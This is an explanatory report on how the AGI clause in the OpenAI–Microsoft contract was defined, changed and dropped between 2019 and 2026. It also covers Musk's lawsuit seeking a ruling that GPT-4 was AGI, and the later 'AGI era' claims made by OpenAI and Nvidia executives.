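The vaccine contracts took effect when WHO declared a pandemic in 2009. A government that thought the disease too mild to be called a pandemic still had a contract in force, and could reduce its order only by negotiating with the manufacturer. The declaration did not settle what "pandemic" meant, and most of the public argument about the definition came after governments had ordered the vaccine.

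## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, a research laboratory controlled by a nonprofit. Microsoft also supplied computing power, and it received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and, later, a share of OpenAI's revenue. A provision known as the AGI clause would change Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI never used the clause, which the companies altered in 2023 and 2025 and dropped in April 2026.

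| Version | Who decided | Test | What changed at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Charter definition | Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI |
| 2023 addition | The board, by a method Microsoft had to approve | Ability to earn investors' maximum profits | Microsoft's exclusive rights ended |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared AGI and an expert panel verified it | Not stated publicly | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods ended |
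| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### 2019: the board decides

The 2019 agreement was 36 pages long and became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is the same except that it uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might together satisfy it. On a strict reading, the contract required a single system that could do most work by itself.

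OpenAI's board decided when a system met the definition. The company explained on its website that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, which covered only "pre-AGI technology". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same idea in OpenAI's original announcement of the deal. OpenAI needed capital for computing but thought building a product would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

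OpenAI got a wealthy backer and kept the technology it cared about most. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained access to research it had struggled to match. In a June 2019 email that GeekWire found in court files, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the company's ability to train models with Google's. Microsoft probably saw little loss in giving up rights to a machine that might never exist.

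OpenAI's public descriptions of the arrangement mentioned no outside arbiter. If Microsoft thought the board had declared AGI too early, its remedy would presumably have been a lawsuit, and a judge would have had to apply the Charter definition to a real machine. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that it is unclear whether anyone could measure a system's performance without first deploying it in real workplaces, or how to count work that a machine can do but that legal or ethical concerns keep it from doing. Companies that buy experimental drugs have a similar problem, because they must agree a price before anyone knows whether the drug works. They often make part of the payment depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date, but no comparable agency certifies AGI.

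### 2023: "Sufficient AGI"

Microsoft committed another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies added a second test. It depended on an unusual feature of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which capped each investor's earnings, with any profits beyond the cap to go to the nonprofit. In another email in the court files, from 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she did not think it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

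The new test, called "Sufficient AGI", used those caps as its standard. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors could claim. The AI did not have to earn the money first. But Microsoft had to approve the method the board used to decide, so it could delay a decision for as long as it kept rejecting the board's proposals.

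Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion, on a total investment of about $13 billion. The figure comes from a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which Musk's lawyers questioned its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about at the trial. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the maximum was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, plus adjustments for inflation. Four 20 per cent increases would have taken it to about $191 billion. If the threshold for Sufficient AGI rose with the maximum, a system that qualified one year might have failed the next without getting any worse.

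The total for all investors is less certain. The Information reported in December 2024 that the maximum for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, was about $100 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the amount OpenAI needed to repay all its investors under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion. The two figures may refer to different groups of investors. Using the larger one would make the threshold for AGI nearly three times as high.

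Reports also differ on how the new test related to the old one. According to the passage from The Information that Willison quotes, AGI arrives "only when" OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits, which suggests that the financial test replaced or at least restricted the Charter definition. The Decoder later described the test as an addition to the original clause that left the Charter definition in place. The Decoder's account fits better with the separate name "Sufficient AGI" and with OpenAI and Microsoft's continued dispute in 2025 over a clause that OpenAI's board could invoke by itself.

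The two tests could easily give different answers. A program that could design medicines but do little else might be capable of earning $100 billion. A system that outperformed people at nearly every job might earn very little if several rivals sold equally good systems at close to cost. The financial test makes more sense as protection for an investor, since it kept Microsoft's exclusive rights in force at least until OpenAI could repay Microsoft.

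### What Microsoft stood to lose

Published accounts differ on which rights Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared before October 2025. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void", which would presumably include rights to models it was already selling. OpenAI's website described a narrower loss, with Microsoft keeping its rights to earlier technology but having none to AGI. GeekWire also writes that Microsoft would have lost access to future models. Microsoft would have had to rebuild its Copilot assistants at once under the broad reading, but under the narrow one it could have kept selling the last model from before AGI while OpenAI sold something better.

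Others thought Microsoft would lose little or nothing. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would receive any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not anyone classed it as AGI. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, similarly said in court that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access that now included AGI. But Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the same day's testimony, reported that Microsoft had no stake in post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and gained one only in 2025.

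The best evidence on this point is the companies' joint announcement of October 2025, which lists as a change that Microsoft's rights to models and products now include "models post-AGI". This would not have been a change if Microsoft already had those rights. Both companies approved the text, so it deserves more weight than an anonymous source or an opposing lawyer. The narrow reading, that Microsoft would have kept its rights to pre-AGI models but gained none to later ones, therefore seems the most likely.

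### The quarrel of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The change would remove the caps on profits and prepare the company to sell shares to the public. An investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of the year.

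Microsoft could block it because the 2019 agreement had given investors a vote on major decisions in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the money. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed, and OpenAI refused to drop it. The companies also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept the clause but made its trigger more remote.

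Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly suggested that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed such claims as "benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in a little over seven years.

A clear advantage of Nadella's test is that neither company could manipulate the result. But it would have been a very slow contractual trigger. Businesses take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and statisticians take longer to measure the effect, so OpenAI could have built a machine that met the Charter definition and waited a decade for the effect to appear in economic figures. A war or financial crisis could have kept growth below 10 per cent even with AGI in wide use. High growth also wouldn't show whose system had caused it. These delays would have suited Microsoft. Still, Nadella was describing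 what he thought mattered about AI, and there is no sign that he proposed the test as wording for the contract.

Microsoft had another reason to want a demanding definition of AGI: The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. Under a modest definition, the ban might have covered the ordinary commercial models Microsoft was trying to build, but if AGI meant a machine that transformed the world economy, Microsoft could have built almost anything. For OpenAI, a modest definition brought its own freedom closer and placed tighter limits on a competitor.

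OpenAI may also have had an interest in leaving the definition vague. In June 2025 Wired reported that the company had drafted but never published a paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which divided progress in AI into stages instead of drawing a single line at AGI. Some people thought publishing it could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, since Microsoft could cite OpenAI's own stages against the claim. OpenAI denied that it had held the ideas back to protect the partnership. Companies abandon drafts for many reasons, so the episode is weak evidence of a motive. The problem was still real, because as long as OpenAI's board had the final decision, the company had little to gain from telling Microsoft in advance how it would decide.

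### October 2025: the expert panel

The companies settled on 28 October 2025. Microsoft approved the restructuring and received a stake of about 27 per cent in the new corporation. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration before it had its main financial effect.

Verification would have ended both OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have run through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and its exclusive right to host the interface through which other businesses use OpenAI's models, lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence". But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. The companies counted models meant only for internal use as research,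 so after the panel's verdict OpenAI could apparently have kept a powerful model from Microsoft by not releasing it.

The agreement also ended the ban on Microsoft building AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits based on the amount of computation used in training. The companies set these well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. The payments still depended on whether experts thought a machine was AGI, rather than on a measurable quantity like computation.

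In the announcement, the companies did not restate the definition or explain how they would choose the experts, what evidence the panel would examine, how long it could take, or whether the losing side could appeal. An independent panel is clearly better than a decision by one of the parties, but someone has to choose its members, and people who share Nadella's view would probably reach a different verdict from people who think language models are already AGI.

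A hypothetical example shows how much could have depended on that choice. Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year and it pays Microsoft 20 per cent, the share reported in the press. If the panel asks for one more year of evidence before verifying AGI, OpenAI pays Microsoft another $10 billion. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI, so if its share of that payment is counted as a $2.7 billion loss, its net gain is $7.3 billion.

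OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so a 20 per cent share would have been about $4 billion. The October terms also spread the payments over a longer period, which would have reduced their value somewhat. Even so, both companies would have had good reason to hire lawyers and contest each appointment to the panel.

Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't much noticed, according to Reuters. Under the new process, a formal declaration of AGI would have ended the revenue payments once a panel verified it. The payments were still running in February 2026, and there is no sign that Altman's remark led to any proceedings under the contract.

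### 2026: the clause ends

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own arrangement had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026).

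Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause. The amended terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April don't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion and noted that the panel had also been removed, so OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that the term no longer has a role in the contract.

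Microsoft gained predictable income that a declaration of AGI could no longer end. It also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold on its cloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI could now sell through Amazon and other cloud companies, and its payments to Microsoft were capped, at $38 billion according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. If OpenAI paid $10 billion a year, as in the hypothetical example, it would reach the cap in less than four years.

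OpenAI also gave up the right to stop paying earlier if it reached AGI. The value of that right depended on how soon the company expected a panel to agree that it had done so. In February Altman had called AGI a "near-term thing". If he expected a panel to verify it in 2027, OpenAI was giving up the chance to avoid up to $30 billion in payments between 2028 and 2030, assuming yearly revenue of $50 billion and ignoring the cap. Access to other clouds may have been worth more than that. Or OpenAI may have expected AGI soon but doubted that it could persuade a panel, which would make the right worth much less than Altman's forecast suggests.

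The companies can still disagree about which sales count as revenue or when OpenAI has reached the cap. Accountants can settle most of these disputes from the books, and a court can if they fail. Unlike the vaccine contracts of 2009, the agreement now depends on a date and a sum of money, which require no declaration.

### Amazon's reported condition

Two days before the February funding round, The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment might also depend on AGI. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), the companies were still negotiating terms under which Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO).

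Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator confirm only the second of these conditions. GeekWire found that Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and would have to buy them if there was an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon had redacted. The obligation would lapse if Amazon had not invested the money by the end of 2028. In its announcement, Amazon had said it expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

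Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden event was not AGI. But his comment doesn't rule out the arrangement The Information described, which would pay out at AGI rather than stop there. Amazon's timetable is better evidence against an AGI condition, at least a demanding one, because a company that expects to meet its conditions within months is probably not waiting for a machine that outperforms humans at most work.

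Amazon then paid the whole amount without an IPO. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reports that Amazon sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion soon afterwards, and that its filing didn't name the milestones that had released the money. The payments don't show that OpenAI had privately persuaded Amazon that it had reached AGI, because the milestones may have concerned something else, such as sales or computing capacity, and Amazon was free to buy the shares early. The reported AGI condition remains unconfirmed, but if it existed, OpenAI spent part of 2026 with two contracts under which reaching AGI would have benefited it financially, by ending its payments to Microsoft and bringing in money from Amazon.

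### Did the definitions follow the money?

The 2023 addition is the clearest case of a definition changing with the money at stake. OpenAI had defined AGI by the work a machine could do. When Microsoft committed ten times as much money as in 2019, the companies added a test based on the profit caps that limited what OpenAI could owe its investors. Improvements in AI don't explain the change. ChatGPT had surprised nearly everyone two months earlier, but nothing about it suggested that general intelligence should be measured by investors' profits.

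The change was confidential, however, and OpenAI kept using its older definition in public. Willison found that the Charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019. Gieryn's scientists drew their boundaries in front of an audience whose support they wanted, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft agreed privately on a financial condition and called it a kind of AGI. This looks more like using a convenient label than trying to change what anyone believed about intelligence.

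In April 2026, two months after confirming the definition of AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft removed any need for it. Neither company announced that it had learned anything new about AGI. AI had improved in those two months, but the biggest change was OpenAI's need to sell through other cloud companies and offer investors predictable finances before an IPO.

In 2025, the two chief executives each held the view of AGI that favoured his own company. Altman thought AGI was close, and OpenAI would gain from an early declaration. Nadella, whose company would lose from one, wanted evidence on the scale of the world economy. They were looking at much the same models, since Microsoft was selling OpenAI's. But their companies had differed in this way before there was a contract. OpenAI's founders had set out to build AGI in 2015. In an email exchange in early 2018, Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI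 research, recalled that he had seen no sign AGI was close when he visited the laboratory the year before. Eric Horvitz, now the company's chief scientist, said he had suggested to OpenAI that they work together on extending human intellect instead of beating it. At least some of Microsoft's scepticism was therefore older than its financial reason for it, though the contract may have made each side more insistent.

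Statements against the speaker's own interest are harder to find. Reuters reports that Altman admitted AI still did some things poorly, including complex reasoning and learning, at a time when verified AGI would have saved OpenAI billions of dollars. The admission is some evidence of candor, although he was also raising money to build superintelligence, and investors are more likely to fund further progress if AI still has room to improve. OpenAI's restraint is perhaps better evidence. Its board never declared AGI, although until October 2025 it could have done so under the Charter definition without verification by a panel. A company that cared only about escaping its obligations might have tried. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and a declaration would probably have ended that negotiation and started a lawsuit.

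### Keeping AGI under nonprofit control

The AGI clause can also be explained without reference to either company's commercial interest. OpenAI's founders believed that AGI could transform the world, and they did not want it to belong to a single for-profit company. They needed Microsoft's money to build it, so they sold Microsoft the technology that came before AGI and kept AGI for the nonprofit. The Decoder describes this as the clause's original purpose and reports that people laughed at it at the time.

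On this account the vague definition was a reasonable choice. In 2019 nobody knew what form AGI would take, and a precise test might have missed it or been met by something trivial. When people can't describe an event in advance, they often appoint someone they trust to recognise it. The nonprofit's board had a duty to humanity under the Charter and no duty to make money for Microsoft. The timing also supports this reading, because OpenAI published the Charter definition in 2018, before it had a contract with Microsoft that could influence the wording.

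The arrangement relied on the board staying independent, which became doubtful in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, and within days Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any employees who followed. The directors reinstated him, and most of them left the board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to some candidates to replace them and supported others, although he said the board could have ignored him. Microsoft therefore had input on who would decide when its own rights ended. Nobody has shown that any director's view of AGI changed as a result, but a decision by the new board to leave Microsoft's rights in place would have been harder to defend as impartial.

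The companies then removed the protection in stages. In October 2025 Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI, which the original clause had withheld. The April 2026 amendment removed what remained of the protection. By then the nonprofit owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI's business, a stake worth nearly $200 billion according to testimony at the trial, and it still appointed the corporation's board. The nonprofit had far more money to spend on its mission than in 2019, but it could no longer keep AGI from Microsoft by declaring that AGI had arrived.

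## Musk's lawsuit: asking a court whether GPT-4 is AGI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it more than $44 million and left its board in February 2018. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court in San Francisco. He said they had broken what he called the "Founding Agreement", in which they agreed with him to develop AGI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity and to publish their technology unless safety required secrecy. Most of the lawsuit was about that claim, but Musk also asked the court to rule that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft left that decision to OpenAI's board.

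### The argument

In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) based his argument on OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, which covered only pre-AGI technology. He argued that if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, and OpenAI had given a for-profit company something it had promised to humanity.

OpenAI had stated on its website that AGI fell outside the licence, which supported the first part of Musk's claim. Musk had more trouble showing that GPT-4 was AGI. He quoted the Charter definition and cited exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and had got 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. He concluded that it was already superior to humans "on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks".

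That phrase resembles the Charter definition but sets a much lower standard. The Charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and "a wide variety" could be far short of most. A task is also only part of a job. A lawyer has to find out what a client wants, chase missing documents and notice when a witness is lying, and the bar exam tests little of this. Musk's version also left out the requirement that the system be highly autonomous.

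Even if GPT-4 met the definition, the board had not declared it AGI. Musk argued that the board was no longer fit to decide. Most of the directors had left after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, and Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked replacements who knew little about AI. He called the new board "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and predicted that it would always treat AGI as a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*.

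Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and outside the licence. He wanted the same ruling for Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project he knew of from press reports, and for other models in development. He also sought an injunction to enforce these rulings. He made the allegation about GPT-4 "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand.

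### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI the day after Musk sued. In a message to staff quoted in Axios' *Memos* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that GPT-4 could solve small tasks in many jobs but that humans still did overwhelmingly more of the economy's work. He added that an AGI would be able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges" and that GPT-4 could not.

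Kwon's first point applies the Charter definition fairly directly, though the amount of work a model does also depends on how quickly businesses adopt it. His second point adds a requirement that is not in the Charter. Most people do valuable work without ever solving a longstanding problem, so a machine could outperform them and still fail Kwon's test. The stricter test suited OpenAI, which was defending its licence to Microsoft. But Kwon did not need it to reach his conclusion, because GPT-4 also fell short of the Charter's easier test.

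OpenAI mostly avoided the question in court. *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the Founding Agreement a fiction and described Musk as a competitor who wanted the company's success for himself. On 27 March they asked the judge to dismiss the whole case, or at least to strike out the requests for rulings on AGI. According to Local News Matters, they argued that Musk didn't know what Q* was, and that courts exist to settle actual disputes and should not speculate about unfinished technology. Musk answered that if a court could not review a model in development, OpenAI could avoid review by keeping it in development forever.

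In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) again changed its description of AGI, this time to "highly advanced" systems that are generally smarter than humans and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. The Charter had said "highly autonomous". Read strictly, the new wording would include a system that needed constant supervision, which would have helped Musk, so the lawyers probably did not choose it to win the argument over GPT-4. They were summarising what the founders had hoped to build in 2015, and they placed GPT-4 "on the path to AGI".

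### The "Sparks" paper

Musk's best evidence came from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. It describes their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and tried to invent tasks unlikely to have appeared in its training data, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code or explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also compared its answers with those of ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. On one mathematical problem quoted in Musk's complaint, GPT-4 reasoned correctly, while ChatGPT made a mistake that suggested it did not understand what inverting a function means.

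"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. It used a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which covers abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The paper said that GPT-4 did not come close to doing everything a human can do. It was judging GPT-4 by the breadth of its abilities, while the licence defined AGI in economic terms. The word "incomplete" was another difficulty for Musk, since an incomplete version of AGI may not yet be AGI.

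Other researchers objected to the paper's methods. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments because the public version of GPT-4 was different. OpenAI had not disclosed what the model was trained on, so it was hard to rule out that it had seen similar problems before. The authors acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. The Decoder pointed to GPT-4's weak results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of research to answer. GAIA's designers had reported that people answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4 with plug-ins.

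"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is weak evidence of candour, even though it seems to go against Microsoft's interest. Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI reached AGI, yet its own employees wrote that an early form of AGI existed. Siegler, a technology commentator, noted the irony that Musk would be using Microsoft's definition against OpenAI. But the claim was also good advertising for Microsoft, which had just increased its investment in OpenAI and was putting GPT-4 into its own products. The contractual risk was remote as long as OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been reached, and describing the system as incomplete reduced the risk further. The researchers may not have been thinking about the contract at all. The paper does show that Microsoft's interest in the clause did not stop its researchers from publishing.

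### Musk's stake and his forecasts

Musk had founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in March 2023. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 at a valuation of $24 billion. If Musk had won everything he asked for, OpenAI would have had to make public its research and technology, which xAI could then have used, and Microsoft would have lost the right to sell GPT-4. In February 2025 he led a bid of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. xAI separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and a judge dismissed that case in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

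Musk had other motives too. He had worried about a single company controlling AGI since at least 2013, when he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and he promised to give any damages to charity. Saying that a rival had already built AGI was also slightly awkward for the owner of xAI, but a ruling that cut Microsoft off from GPT-4 would have helped xAI far more than the embarrassment hurt it.

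His public forecasts are harder to reconcile with the complaint. In May 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In a 2023 interview described by Fortune (2024), when he was frustrated that investors gave Tesla too little credit for its AI, he called a Tesla that could drive without human supervision "baby AGI". In February 2024 he told a court that AGI had existed for almost a year. On 8 April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that if AGI meant a machine smarter than the smartest human, it would probably arrive the next year or within two years. In October 2025 he gave xAI's next model, Grok 5, a 10 per cent chance of achieving AGI.

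The complaint and the Tangen interview were less than six weeks apart, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference. Musk was using different definitions, stressing in the complaint that GPT-4 reasoned better than average humans and comparing machines in the interview with the smartest human. He may not have contradicted himself, because he told Tangen which definition he was using, and lawyers write complaints to present the strongest arguable case. Still, he used the lower standard when a finding of AGI would have hurt OpenAI and Microsoft. By that standard, his company's much later model should have been certain to qualify.

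### From the second complaint to the verdict

Musk dropped the state case in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on OpenAI's objections, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The new complaint kept the AGI claim, but only as a fallback. In the passage reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he first asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the court found the licence valid, he wanted it to rule that GPT-4, its successors GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and OpenAI's next models were AGI.

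In November he added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant, which brought the case to 26 claims, and asked for a preliminary injunction. None of the four orders he requested depended on AGI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused all four in March 2025. The 16-page *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) does not mention AGI. The judge was interested in whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. She called that question a "toss-up" and offered an early trial on it if the secondary claims were postponed.

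On 1 May she dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract. Both sides agreed that no single document contained one, and she did not accept a series of emails as a substitute (Courthouse News Service, *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk’s OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain*, 2025). She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract, and that Altman and Brockman had obtained his money by fraud. Those claims depended on what they had promised about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, so a jury could decide them without knowing whether GPT-4 was AGI. In October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to end the case without a trial, listing the charitable trust as the first issue. She sent the case to a jury in January 2026 (Burnson, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

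Jury selection began on 27 April 2026, the same day OpenAI published the amended terms that ended the AGI clause. By then Musk's side had changed its reading of the contract. In 2024 he had argued that Microsoft "obtained no rights to AGI", but at the trial his lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Microsoft's access now included AGI. Each reading helped Musk when he used it, the first by excluding GPT-4 from Microsoft's licence and the second by showing how much the nonprofit had given away. But the new reading may simply reflect better information, since Musk had relied on OpenAI's public description of the licence in 2024 and the lawyers had since obtained internal documents.

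The judge kept wider questions about advanced AI out of the trial. When Molo asked what his expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could discuss, she told him that existential risk was outside the trial's scope. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the value of the failed claims at $150 billion. The verdict did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Lateness would have been a much weaker objection to that claim, since Musk first made it less than a year after OpenAI released the model.

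### What a court can do with the word

If a judge had reached the question of whether GPT-4 was AGI, the simplest approach would have been to apply the contract's own wording. A vague definition can still settle an easy case, and GPT-4 was probably one, because it could not work for long without supervision and did not outperform people at most jobs. The judge could have ruled against Musk without saying where AGI begins. A later model that did half of all office work unaided would have been much harder to judge.

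The contract also named the board as the decision-maker. American courts are usually reluctant to override a decision that a contract leaves to someone else, unless that person acted dishonestly or in bad faith. The dispute would then have been about what the directors knew about GPT-4, whether they had ever considered if it was AGI, and whether Microsoft had influenced them. Judges have far more practice with such questions than with measuring intelligence. Musk's attack on the new board was therefore a better legal argument than his appeal to GPT-4's exam scores, although he would still have had to explain why someone outside the Microsoft contract could enforce it.

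Experts could also have told a jury what GPT-4 was able to do, and they might largely have agreed. But Bubeck and Kwon differed mainly over what "AGI" requires, and expertise in AI does not establish which meaning two companies intended in a contract. Federal judges must also check that an expert's method is reliable, which would have made it awkward to rely on a paper whose authors called their own approach informal.

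Courts generally avoid a hard question when an easier one will end the case, and here the easier one was whether Musk had sued in time. The verdict came almost 27 months after his first complaint, and by then the AGI clause no longer existed.

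## OpenAI's "AGI era" announcement of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after it and Microsoft had dropped the AGI clause from their contract. Astra can operate a computer much as a person does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and design software. At a press briefing that day, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he closed by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reported that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

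"For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world but does not claim that it is AGI. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not worked out that way.

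Two days earlier, Sam Altman had dismissed the term AGI on a podcast episode, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes him as calling it a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". He may have stopped slightly short of that. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) gives a longer quotation, in which he says he was "going to say it's like an irrelevant marketing term", and *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) also reports that he almost called it one.

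### Huang's declaration

On 6 September Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's qualifications. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang said Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would come online next. Nvidia, which had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, sells those chips and gains if customers believe that buying more of them produces more intelligence.

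Huang's earlier statements make it hard to tell what he thought had arrived. In 2024, as 吴 recalls, he said AGI might be five years away if it meant passing almost any exam designed for humans. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a different test, which Fortune (2026) called "very unusual". The AI had to be able to start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang told him that AGI already existed. On Nvidia's earnings call in August he said the company had "achieved AGI" and almost immediately dismissed the milestone as "senseless", according to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September. Huang had an interest in selling chips throughout, but his test changed or disappeared between these statements.

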